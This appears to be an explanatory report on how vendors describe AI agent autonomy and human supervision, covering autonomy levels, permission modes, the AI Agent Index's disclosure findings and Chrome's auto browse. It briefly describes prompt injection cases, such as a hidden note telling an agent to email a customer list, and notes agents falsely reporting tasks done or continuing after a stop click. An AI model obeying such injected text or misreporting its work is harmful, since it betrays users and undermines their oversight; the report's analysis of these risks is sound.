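# How vendors describe the autonomy and supervision of AI agents, and what deployments show

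## What agent autonomy and supervision mean

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to reach a goal that a user sets. People use agents to write and test code, fill in web forms, answer customers and maintain company records. Vendors tend to advertise how much an agent can finish alone. In their manuals, the same vendors ask users to watch the agent and check its work, and their contracts cover who pays if it goes wrong. The advertising, manuals and contracts are not always consistent with each other or with what agents do in use.

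Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers and companies use the word "agent" and found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes the user's absence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes the model's control over its own steps and tools. A program that stops to ask the user at every turn can meet Anthropic's definition, but it hardly works "independently", as OpenAI's requires. These differences confuse users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own part in the work, and some misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

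### The loop

An agent works by repeating a cycle. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a manual page for the company's coding agent, divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The model uses each result to choose the next step, and one request can require dozens of steps. Browser agents do much the same with web pages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page, describes a model that works from screenshots of a browser window, clicks buttons, fills in forms and adjusts when it hits an error.

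The cycle stops when the model judges the job complete or needs more information. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something "it believes works". Within the loop, then, the agent checks its own work. The tests can catch some errors, but they may well pass even if the model has misread the request.

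An agent's wrong step takes effect as soon as the tool runs, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until somebody reads it and acts on it. The chatbot's reader is a safeguard, though a weak one. An agent's user may first learn of a sent email or deleted records from the summary at the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote or advised on under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attributes agents' heightened risk to their autonomy, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

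How much harm an agent's step does depends on which system it affects. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the file. Anthropic warns that these copies can't cover remote systems such as databases and deployments. The warning matters most for production systems, the live systems that customers use. Recovering from a wiped test database might take an afternoon, while wiping the production database can shut down the business until somebody finds a backup.

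The loop also lets outsiders influence the agent, because whatever it reads can shape its next step. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. This can happen even if the user typed nothing wrong. Lassiter and Bent give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to move $5,000 out of the user's checking account.

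### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined job. Autonomy is also separate from what an agent's tools allow it to do. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can only use a calculator, which makes it highly autonomous but probably fairly harmless.

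They concede that capability can influence autonomy, and in practice the two probably rise together, since few people want to leave a bad agent unattended. But a vendor can improve its model without making the agent consult the user less often. When an agent deletes something it shouldn't have, one explanation is that the model made a mistake, and another is that someone decided to let the agent delete things without approval.

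The framework has five levels, L1 to L5, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues run one request, for a research report, through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer to show that autonomy can vary independently of them. The differences are clearer with a riskier task, so suppose a shop owner wants an agent to remove duplicate customer records from the shop's production database.

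At L1 she is the operator. She makes the plan and does most of the work, and the agent helps when she calls on it, perhaps by suggesting a query that finds records with the same email address. It runs nothing that she hasn't asked for or approved, so she can prevent any deletion. (She also has to know how to clean up a database, which may be why she wanted an agent.)

At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She might delegate the search for duplicates and do the deleting herself. She can see everything the agent does and take over at any moment, but the steps she delegated now run while she is busy with her own.

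At L3, she advises the agent as a consultant. The agent leads the planning and the work, and asks for her preferences, such as which address is right when two records differ. She can comment, pause the agent, or have it redo a step, but she may be unable to take over or edit its output herself. Pausing protects only the records the agent hasn't reached yet.

At L4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it can't go on without her. It may need a password, have hit a failure it can't get around, or have reached an action that needs her approval. She can specify such actions before the job starts. If she lists deletions, the agent will ask before deleting any records, and she can refuse. If she doesn't, the agent will ask before merging two records only if it classes the merge as consequential, and Feng and colleagues think it may be hard to tell reliably which actions are consequential.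 They also worry that a disengaged user will approve whatever the agent proposes.

At L5 the user is an observer. The agent makes every decision and works around every obstacle. The user can read its activity log, but her only control is an emergency switch that shuts the agent off. If the agent is deleting a database, the switch can protect only the data that remains. A small database could be gone before she uses the switch, because deleting it takes less time than reading the log entry. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of L5 outweigh its benefits in most cases, though they allow for it in a sealed test environment, or where the material is so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

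Feng and colleagues point out that if an L4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what an L5 agent does alone, the risks are similar. A shop owner who clicks "approve" without reading is, in practice, an observer. Real products are also harder to assign to a level than imaginary ones, partly because changing a product's settings can move it to another level.

### Supervision before, during and after an action

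Supervision means that a person checks an agent before, during or after it acts, and can stop or correct it. The timing of the checks determines what they can achieve.

Supervision before an action usually takes the form of a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A user can also approve a whole plan or set limits for the entire job. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats such job-wide limits as a distinct kind of oversight, separate from real-time monitoring and periodic audit. Checking beforehand is the only kind of supervision that helps when an action can't be reversed.

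*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that approving every action is inherently impossible when an agent plans and acts across a long task. This is slightly overstated, since Manual mode comes close to requiring approval for every action. However, users may not read each prompt when there are dozens of them.

Users can turn off all or almost all permission prompts by running an agent in a bypass mode. Claude Code has such a mode, and so does Cortex Code, an agent from the data company Snowflake. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns that the agent can still make destructive changes and "you just won't be asked first". Anthropic's engineers call Claude Code's bypass mode "unsafe in most situations", and the company's manual restricts it to isolated environments and says it offers no protection against prompt injection. The first time a user starts an interactive session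 with the mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Anthropic also offers an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews most actions in the user's place. This may be a good safeguard, but it isn't supervision, because no person does the checking.

During an action, supervision means watching and interrupting. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, a guide to its office agent Work, describes a live checklist of steps and a stop button. Mistral does not guarantee that the button will interrupt a running action, and says that if the action has already reached an outside system, the user should "consider it as done". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a monitor also needs some signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one, and cites 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley showing that human vigilance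 decays.

After the agent finishes, the user can review its work and perhaps undo it. GitHub, which hosts program code, has an agent that submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to check these requests thoroughly before merging. If a project requires approvals, the user's own doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve the request. Review can prevent mistakes here because it happens before the agent's work changes the main code. The shop's database has no such step unless somebody builds one, so a user reviewing a deletion there would learn of it only after it had happened.

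Reviewing agents' work also takes people's time. GitHub reports in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* that more than one in five code reviews on its site now involve an agent, and that a developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning while human capacity to review them hasn't kept up. GitHub has an interest in saying this because it sells automated code review, but its reasoning is hard to dispute.

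### "Human in the loop" and "you're in control"

Two common phrases blur these timings. One is "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses help to train the model. Later definitions still differ. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, as summarised in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, list human in the loop as one of three approaches to oversight and define it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which a person can have without ever using.

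*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses stricter definitions: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Similarly, in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a person is in the loop only if the system can produce no output without them, and on the loop if they can correct its output. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for someone who reviews and steers while the agent runs, which would mostly count as "on the loop" under the stricter definitions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) denies that the phrase names a yes-or-no safeguard and lists positions that range from setting the goal to investigating an incident. Legal scholars had the same problem before agents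 were common. *Trustworthy AI. A cooperative approach* (2023) says it isn't clear where in the loop the human should be placed.

So three vendors could each offer the shop owner a product with a human in the loop. One product asks her before it deletes records, another shows her the deletions as they happen, and the third gives her a log the next morning. Each vendor could cite a definition that supports its claim, but only the product that asks beforehand lets her save the records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after an irreversible act.

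Vendors also use "you're in control" to describe different kinds of supervision. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the launch announcement of July 2025, told users "you're always in control" and explained that ChatGPT requests permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task. The phrase there covers both permission before an action and intervention during a task. Mistral AI tells users that they stay in control by following the steps as they appear, stopping early and asking for corrections, and states that there is no upfront plan to approve. Its use of the phrase covers only supervision while the agent is running, although Work has separate approvals for sensitive actions. Mistral's guide ends with a "control checklist" for reviewing the finished output.

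Both companies explain what they mean right beside the phrase. The phrase becomes misleading when it is repeated without that explanation, or when a change in settings makes it inaccurate. Mistral also promises that nothing important happens in a connected tool without the user's approval, but a user who selects "Always allow" for a function approves future calls before anyone has seen them.

### Four kinds of vendor text

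The weight of a vendor's claim about an agent depends on where the vendor makes it. The law varies by country, but the main rules are fairly consistent.

Marketing is aimed at buyers, journalists and investors, and includes launch announcements, product pages and what executives say on stage. It often isn't part of the contract, and courts tend not to hold vendors liable for vague praise. Specific claims are riskier for the vendor, because consumer and advertising law forbids misleading ones, and investors who relied on a false one may be able to sue.

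Documentation means the manuals, help pages and warnings inside the product for people who use or administer the agent. Vendors usually promise little in it, but it can matter a good deal in a dispute because it shows which dangers the vendor knew about and what the vendor told users to do about them. Some business contracts also include a promise that the product will work as the documentation describes.

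The terms of service are the contract between the vendor and the customer, who has typically accepted them without reading them. They have the most direct legal weight of the four because they set out what each side owes the other, but a court may refuse to enforce a term that conflicts with the law.

A vendor's statement after an incident addresses affected customers, the press and sometimes a regulator. It rarely creates new obligations, but a legal opponent can use it as evidence. The vendor drafts it knowing this, so it is an interested party's account of events.

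Some texts fit more than one category. Claude Code's bypass dialog is a warning inside a product, but it also contains a contract-like request that the user accept responsibility. The legal effect of clicking to accept would depend on the accompanying terms and local law.

Suppose the shop's customer records disappear. What had the vendor promised, and in what kind of text? Had it asked the owner to approve each deletion, watch the agent work, or check afterwards? What did the agent and the people around it do, according to logs, court filings or independent accounts where they exist, and not only the vendor's statement? Who bore the loss? It could be the vendor, the owner, or a customer whose order was lost with the records and who didn't know the shop used an agent.

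## What thirty agent products disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of thirty widely used agents had told the public about them by 31 December 2025. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents and found ample information about what they could do but little about safety. The new edition covers fewer agents in more depth and also rates each one on the five autonomy levels, which Feng helped to devise.

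### How the researchers chose and described the products

The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for significant agents, checked the answers against existing lists, and compiled 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to reach at least L2, choose its own tools, make changes in the systems it worked on, and manage three or more tool calls without help. It also had to be on public sale or free to use, need no programming skill, and handle general tasks. The requirement to handle general tasks excluded GitHub Copilot, which only writes code, but not Claude Code, which people can use for other work. The product also had to be popular, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to one of several industry safety groups.

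The sample consists of well-known products, mostly from large companies. It includes only products with some autonomy, so the results can't show how much autonomy agents have in general. Smaller vendors may disclose more or less than these companies do.

Twelve of the thirty, including Claude Code and ChatGPT agent, are chat products with tools. Five are browser agents, which click and type on web pages or control a phone or computer. The other thirteen are enterprise platforms, where businesses set up agents for tasks such as updating records and answering support requests.

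Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, including its price, legal owner, stop button and safety tests. Seven of the researchers each took a group of fields across all thirty products, and a second person reviewed every entry. They wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that something didn't exist, a distinction that matters a good deal for the disclosure counts.

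The team used only public information. Where possible they opened accounts and tried demos, but they ran no experiments. A claim in an entry that an agent asks before it pays for something usually comes from the vendor, and the team did not test whether the agent always asks. The ratings therefore describe products as their vendors present them.

The researchers emailed each vendor a link to its draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% replied, and only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. Christmas fell within that period, which may partly explain the low response rate. Most entries therefore rest on the researchers' reading of public documents, without the vendor's confirmation.

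### Autonomy by type of product

| Type | Products | Autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1 to L2 during setup, L3 to L5 once running | 69 of 104 (66%) |

A typical chat agent carries out one set of actions and then waits for the user's next message, so the user can regularly redirect it. Browser agents tend to carry on until they finish. Staufer and colleagues rate Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, at L4 to L5, and report that users can't easily step in once a task has started. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout.

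These ranges are generalisations, and several products fall outside them. ChatGPT agent counts as a chat product but is rated L2 to L4. Claude Code runs from L1 to L4 depending on its mode. Perplexity's chat product is at L2 in ordinary use and L5 in "deep research", and OpenAI's Atlas browser is at L2 to L4, lower than its type would suggest. The type of product is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent will do alone, and the mode matters more. Someone who types every request into the same box may not realise which ones will start the agent acting on the web.

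Enterprise platforms have two ranges because customers first design an agent and then leave it to run. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, has an agent builder called Breeze. Staufer and colleagues put Breeze at L1 to L3 while a customer designs an agent, and at L5 once the agent starts automatically in response to an event.

Suppose the shop owner with the duplicate customer records uses a builder like this one. She fills in a template, tries the agent on a few records, and reviews and corrects its proposals. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, so the agent waits for her during these trials. She is pleased with it and adds a trigger so that it runs whenever a new record arrives. Agents started by a trigger can work in the background without approval. One night a mailing-list import adds 3,000 records. The agent merges every pair that shares an email address, including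 the records of married couples, and she finds out when a customer complains.

She did test the agent, perhaps quite carefully. But she sat in front of it during every test, so she learned how well it matched records (its capability) and very little about what it would do while she was asleep. The approval prompts made this worse, because she had seen them every time and had no particular reason to expect them to stop.

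Stopping such an agent may also be difficult. For Breeze and three other products (IBM's watsonx, n8n and Alibaba's MobileAgent), Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent. On some enterprise platforms, the customer can stop an agent only by stopping all of them at once or withdrawing the deployment.

The gap between setup and use varies, and it can be hard to judge from the outside. In *Copilot Agents*, the AI Agent Index's entry for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the researchers rate the finished agents at L2 to L4 and note that an agent "comes back to the user for confirmation". Yet Staufer and colleagues also list Copilot Studio among six platforms whose agents often run on triggers with no human involvement during the task. Both descriptions can be true because customers build very different agents with Copilot Studio, but someone who read only the entry would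 expect an agent to ask for confirmation.

The researchers rated each platform on the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. An L5 rating therefore shows the most autonomy the platform allows, and many customers presumably run less autonomous agents.

### What is missing

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" and reports that only four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The count is a little rough because the summary doesn't give a cut-off for "frontier", and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use isn't one of the thirty listed products, so it presumably counts towards one of Google's three entries.

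Of the thirty products, 25 disclose no internal safety results, and 23 have no public information about testing by outsiders. Claude Code was the only product with some information in all eight safety fields, which cover matters such as guardrails, risk evaluations and known incidents. Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi each had information in only one.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the press release of February 2026, reported no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields. After revisions, Staufer and colleagues now give 227, which means they could fill in about five fields out of six. The gaps are concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% of all other fields, from pricing to memory. In February, browser agents looked worst by a single percentage point, but since the revisions enterprise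 platforms do.

The safety documents that enterprise vendors publish are mostly certificates of compliance with security and privacy standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These certificates help customers judge whether a vendor protects their data, but not whether an agent will make mistakes such as merging the wrong records.

### Why a report on the model doesn't cover the agent

Nearly all of the thirty products run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose makers publish long safety reports about them. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many agent developers more or less rely on those reports and disclose little or nothing about how safe their own agents are.

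A developer who builds an agent from a model changes what the model can do. The developer gives it tools, standing instructions and a memory, and decides when it must ask for permission. Suppose a tester asks the bare model to help steal a customer list, and it refuses. An agent that a shop later builds from the model will probably never get such a request, but it might get a new customer record with an instruction hidden in the notes field, telling it to email the customer list to a stranger. If the agent follows that instruction, the damage depends on whether it has an email tool, whether it can read the whole list, and whether a person has to approve the message. The model's maker couldn't have tested any of this, because the shop's agent didn't exist yet.

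A report on the model still has some value to customers, because a model that is easily fooled by hidden instructions is a bad basis for any agent. The line between reports on models and reports on agents is also less sharp than the count of four suggests. In the entry for Claude Code, Staufer and colleagues cite the system card (Anthropic's published safety report) for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on agentic misuse and the results of an outside benchmark for attacks on tool use. Under their rules, evaluations of a model count if the vendor puts them properly in the context of the agent. A stricter reader might say that Claude Code, the best-documented of the thirty agents, owes part of its score to a report on its model.

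### Who is accountable for the finished agent

The same layering makes it hard to say who is responsible when an agent causes harm. Breeze uses only OpenAI's models. OpenAI trains the model, HubSpot builds the platform around it, and the shop owner writes the agent's instructions, connects it to her records and sets the trigger. OpenAI knows nothing about her trigger, HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will build, and she can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues call the running agent "a joint product of the platform and the business user" and warn that in such chains no single party bears clear responsibility.

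After the bad merge, OpenAI, HubSpot and the owner each have a plausible defence. OpenAI's model passed its tests, HubSpot's platform offered an approval setting, and the owner used the template as she found it. In the version of their paper for the June 2026 FAccT conference, Staufer and colleagues call HubSpot's arrangement "safety delegation", in which the platform emphasises compliance and leaves the safeguards for a particular agent to the customer. This isn't unreasonable, since of the three, only the owner knows that couples share email addresses. But she also knows the least about how the agent works, and HubSpot publishes little that would help her. It has commissioned a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but has not published the method or the results.

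OpenAI makes both ChatGPT agent and its underlying model, and can see how the agent runs, so it can test the whole system. Most vendors in the sample can't, because they buy their models from other companies.

### "A weaker form of safety washing"

Safety washing means making a product look safer than the evidence warrants. Staufer and colleagues accuse the industry of a weaker form of it, in which companies publish high-level safety frameworks but only selectively disclose the evidence needed to assess the risk. Vendors cite such a framework for half of the thirty products but publish internal safety results for only five.

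An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, though. Microsoft reports that internal and external testers attack its Copilot products, but it directs readers to a separate portal for the findings. Other companies may share results with large customers under confidentiality agreements, or publish in a language other than English or Mandarin, the only two the researchers covered. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. The University of Cambridge describes developers as "withholding evidence", but the study's method can't establish that. Some developers may have no evidence at all, which would be worse than withholding it.

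Only nine of the thirty products come with published scores on capability benchmarks, so the contrast with capabilities is also weaker than it seems. Vendors describe features at length, but most publish few measurements of any kind, and it would be fairer to criticize them for that general lack. The criticism is still serious, because a customer choosing between two agents can't tell an untested one from one whose tests are private, and she may have to supervise both as if they were untested.

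### A fuller account from Microsoft

The ratings and counts describe the end of 2025, and vendors have kept changing their products and documents since then. The researchers wrote "None found" under guardrails for Copilot Studio, but Microsoft's *Application Card* for the product describes filters for harmful content and guardrails against actions outside an agent's defined scope. The card is undated, so it is unclear whether Microsoft published it after the cut-off or the researchers missed it.

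The card lists nine kinds of risk that Microsoft tested for, including hate speech, self-harm and attempts to trick the model, but gives no results. It also says that Copilot Studio "evaluates only text-based interactions", although the same document promotes agents that respond to events, update records and start workflows without anyone typing anything. Microsoft's tests do cover some actions, since they count misuse of tools as a failure, but most of the listed risks concern what an agent writes rather than the kind of action that caused the shop owner's problem.

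Microsoft advises customers to address that problem by adding approval steps for high-impact actions, such as financial transactions, and by limiting automation to reversible tasks where they can. This is sensible, and it would have saved the shop's records, but the customer has to know she needs an approval step and then build it herself.

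## Google Chrome's auto browse

Auto browse is a browser agent built into Google Chrome. A user types a request into a side panel, and Google's Gemini model opens websites, follows links and fills in forms to complete it. Google launched the feature on 28 January 2026 for American subscribers to its two most expensive AI plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra, which then cost about $20 and $250 a month. It later extended the feature to Android phones and to India. McNeal (2026) reports in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google added subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in both countries on 3 December.

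### "Sit back" and "You're responsible"

On its product page for Gemini in Chrome, Google invites people to "Sit back and put Gemini on auto browse" and offers to do tedious tasks for them. The launch post, *The new era of browsing*, similarly promises an agent that "handles multi-step chores on your behalf". The help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, is much stricter. It states that "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases.

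The product page and the help page are undated, but their contents give rough dates. The product page mentions India, where auto browse was available by mid-October 2026, but not the AI Plus plan, so Google probably last revised it in the autumn. The newest copy of the help page has a section on Gemini Spark, a longer-running agent that Google connected to Chrome at the end of July. An earlier copy without that section has the same sentence about responsibility. Google therefore kept the stricter wording when it updated the help page, while telling people on the product page to sit back.

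On the product page, Google assures users that they are "in charge" and can pause Gemini at any time. The help page also has a passage headed "You're in control", but there Google makes users responsible for monitoring, adding that its safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring". Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk".

TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that users "do not need to monitor the process" because Chrome alerts them when a task is complete or needs their permission. This contradicts the help page, and someone who reads only about the launch could easily miss what that page says. The wording is TechSpot's, not Google's, but it is a natural way to understand a product that works in the background.

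### From the plan to the checkout

In one of Google's examples, a user finds a photo of a party and asks auto browse to buy similar decorations within a budget. Google gives the user several chances to supervise the task.

Gemini first shows users a plan. Google asks them to check that Gemini has understood their request, the page they are on and their personal details, and the task does not start until they click "Start Task". This check can catch a misunderstanding, such as the wrong budget. It is less useful against bad choices later in the task, because Gemini picks the shops and may share users' details with them.

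While the agent works, its tab glows and the side panel lists each step, as 9to5Google (2026) reported at launch. The user can watch, or visit other sites and wait for a notification.

Google's commitment to seeking the user's consent is firmer for some steps than for others. Gemini "asks" for permission before it uses Google Password Manager to sign in to a site. It "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. It "may ask" the user to take over to make a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The wording is therefore weakest for a group that includes payments, probably the step the user cares about most.

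Press reports tended to drop these hedges. 9to5Google wrote that Gemini requires the user to press the buy button, and Captain (2026) wrote in *Chrome’s New AI Can Shop and Log In for You* that auto browse "won't complete a purchase on its own". Google's list of possible mistakes, however, includes "Completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission". Both can be true if the safeguard usually works but occasionally fails. Gemini presumably has to recognise that a button will place an order before it can stop and ask, and a button marked "Continue" may place an order on one site but only open the next page on another. The password step may have firmer wording because the password manager is a separate program that doesn't share her passwords with Gemini.

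If the handover works, she reaches the checkout with a full cart. By reading it, she can catch some of the other errors on Google's list, such as a wrong quantity or a forgotten item. But by then Gemini may already have given her details to a shop she wouldn't have trusted. Google also warns that Gemini may report that a task is done when it isn't, so a user who relies on the final notification may need to verify it.

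She can stop an ordinary auto browse task at any point by clicking "Stop", taking over or closing the tab. Stopping Spark is less simple. If she clicks "Stop" in the side panel while Spark is using her browser, Google says that Gemini "tries to figure out the next steps to continue your task". It may end the task, or switch to another tool or to a remote browser on a different machine. To cancel the whole job, she has to click a different "Stop" in Spark's own text box. Turning off her computer may not end the job either, since Spark can switch to the remote browser.

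Spark has its own safeguards. Google says Spark will ask for confirmation before every task that involves browsing, and the remote browser stops when a site requires the user to sign in. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reported that sensitive actions still require approval. Still, a user who sees something going wrong and clicks the nearest stop button could reasonably think she had ended the task.

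### How long watching would take

Google allows AI Ultra subscribers up to 200 auto browse tasks a day and AI Pro subscribers up to 20, and several can run at once. Google doesn't give a typical task duration, so any estimate of the time needed to watch them all one after another has to rely on durations from other agents.

For Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?*, Nicholas De Leon timed three rivals to auto browse (OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and the Copilot Mode in Microsoft's Edge) as they booked a restaurant, compared two laptops and summarised five emails. The runs that produced a result took between about 40 seconds and 6.5 minutes, typically two minutes. Harder jobs take longer. On *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several websites, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 15.3 minutes per task.

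| Assumed time per task | Watching 20 tasks (AI Pro limit) | Watching 200 tasks (AI Ultra limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 6.5 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes | 21 hours 40 minutes |
| 15.3 minutes | 5 hours 6 minutes | 51 hours |

At two minutes a task, an Ultra subscriber who used the whole allowance would spend most of a working day watching Chrome. At 15.3 minutes a task, nobody could properly supervise them all, because fitting them into a day would mean running at least three at once and following every one without sleeping.

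These are upper limits, and probably very few people come near 200 tasks. A Pro subscriber could watch 20 short tasks in 40 minutes. For most users, the time it takes to watch a single task matters more than the quota. Someone who watches an agent from start to finish saves time only if the agent is faster than she is, though she might still prefer watching to typing. De Leon found it just as easy, and arguably faster, to book the table himself on his phone. Much of the time auto browse can save comes from doing something else while it runs, which is how Google promotes it.

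### Google's case

Under the heading "Monitor important & sensitive tasks", Google asks users to pay extra attention when, for instance, Gemini is signed in to sites with financial, legal or medical information. This suggests that a user can sit back while Gemini compares toasters and pay attention when it opens her bank's website. That is sensible advice, and it makes the slogan easier to reconcile with the help page.

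It doesn't reconcile them completely. Google also asks for extra attention to anything "where a mistake could be a problem". That seems to include most purchases and travel bookings, which are among Google's leading examples. The sentence about responsibility has no exception for minor tasks either.

On the help page, however, Google is unusually frank with paying customers about the risks. It calls the agent "experimental", concedes that its safeguards can't guarantee protection, and describes how a malicious web page could make Gemini post a user's private information or send their emails to a stranger. Google has also built protections that don't depend on the user. According to Captain, they check whether sites are legitimate, isolate untrusted content and compare each action with the user's goal. Mike Torres, vice president of product for Chrome, told him that auto browse is "designed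 to be as secure as we can make it".

More confirmation prompts wouldn't necessarily help, because each one makes the agent less convenient. When Edge asked De Leon for permission just to browse Samsung's website, he praised Microsoft's "admirable sensitivity to security" but complained that the interruption defeated the purpose of an automated agent. Google faces the same tradeoff, and asking before payments and messages but not before every click seems about right.

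The stronger complaint is about where Google puts its warnings. The footnote to "Sit back" on the product page covers only which subscribers can use the feature. Google could easily add a short reminder there to check the cart before paying.

### What happens in use

The little public evidence about auto browse itself is mostly journalists' impressions. It includes no error count over a large number of tasks, and Google's list of possible mistakes gives no frequencies.

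Impressions are fairly positive. Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, tried auto browse in India in October 2026 and found it useful, "but only on a short leash". Kanchwala recommends it for tedious, low-stakes jobs that are easy to undo, and would let it fill a cart but not press "pay". Kanchwala also warns that a habit of tapping "yes" defeats the confirmation prompts, a problem called approval fatigue. TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome*, from August, was more enthusiastic and called Spark perfect for "all the boring bits online". The writer liked that it keeps working after the user closes the browser, although she can no longer see what it is doing there. Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, says he used auto browse to complete a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter. His account is not neutral, but the form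 is a good example of a job that people would gladly hand over and still want to check.

There is more evidence about rival browsers, but most of it dates from late 2025, before auto browse existed. Agents have improved quickly since then, so these tests are a better guide to the kinds of errors agents make than to how often they make them now. In De Leon's tests, Atlas did well on all three errands. When asked to book a Mexican restaurant in Tucson, Comet first searched in the Caribbean, and Edge got stuck on its first attempt. Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren’t Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) reported occasional bugs and failures on seemingly simple requests after a month with Atlas, Comet and others. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*, The Verge found that no AI browser it tried could do complex tasks reliably. By contrast,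 BGR's *I Tested 5 AI-Powered Web Browsers* describes Comet finding more than two dozen research papers in three minutes, a search that would ordinarily have taken the writer half an hour. Searches like that suit an unsupervised agent well, because a poor result wastes little more than the time it takes to notice it.

An obvious failure, like a search in the wrong country, is also easy to supervise, but partly finished work is harder. On the *CAP* benchmark, Comet scored 48% for partial completion, the best of the agents tested, but fully completed only 6% of the tasks. The tasks were deliberately hard, and the benchmark didn't include Chrome. Even so, a user who received work like Comet's would have to find the missing parts, which could mean going through much of the task again.

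In interviews and other early research with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users of AI agents could describe paying less attention but often didn't notice it at the time. The sample is tiny and the research wasn't specifically about browsers. If the finding holds more widely, though, advice to monitor carefully will have limited effect, because users who have stopped monitoring may believe they are still doing it.

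People who struggle to read a screen have some of the best reasons to want a browser agent, but it is also harder for them to supervise one by watching it click. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) followed a technology expert with low vision who used Comet to navigate the web. The study, which covers only this one expert user, was positive about the potential of such browsers but found that they gave him limited control.

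### What OpenAI and Perplexity ask of users

OpenAI and Perplexity describe the user's role differently. When De Leon switched OpenAI's Atlas to agent mode, it displayed a warning before the task began that the feature was experimental. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has publicly called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem".

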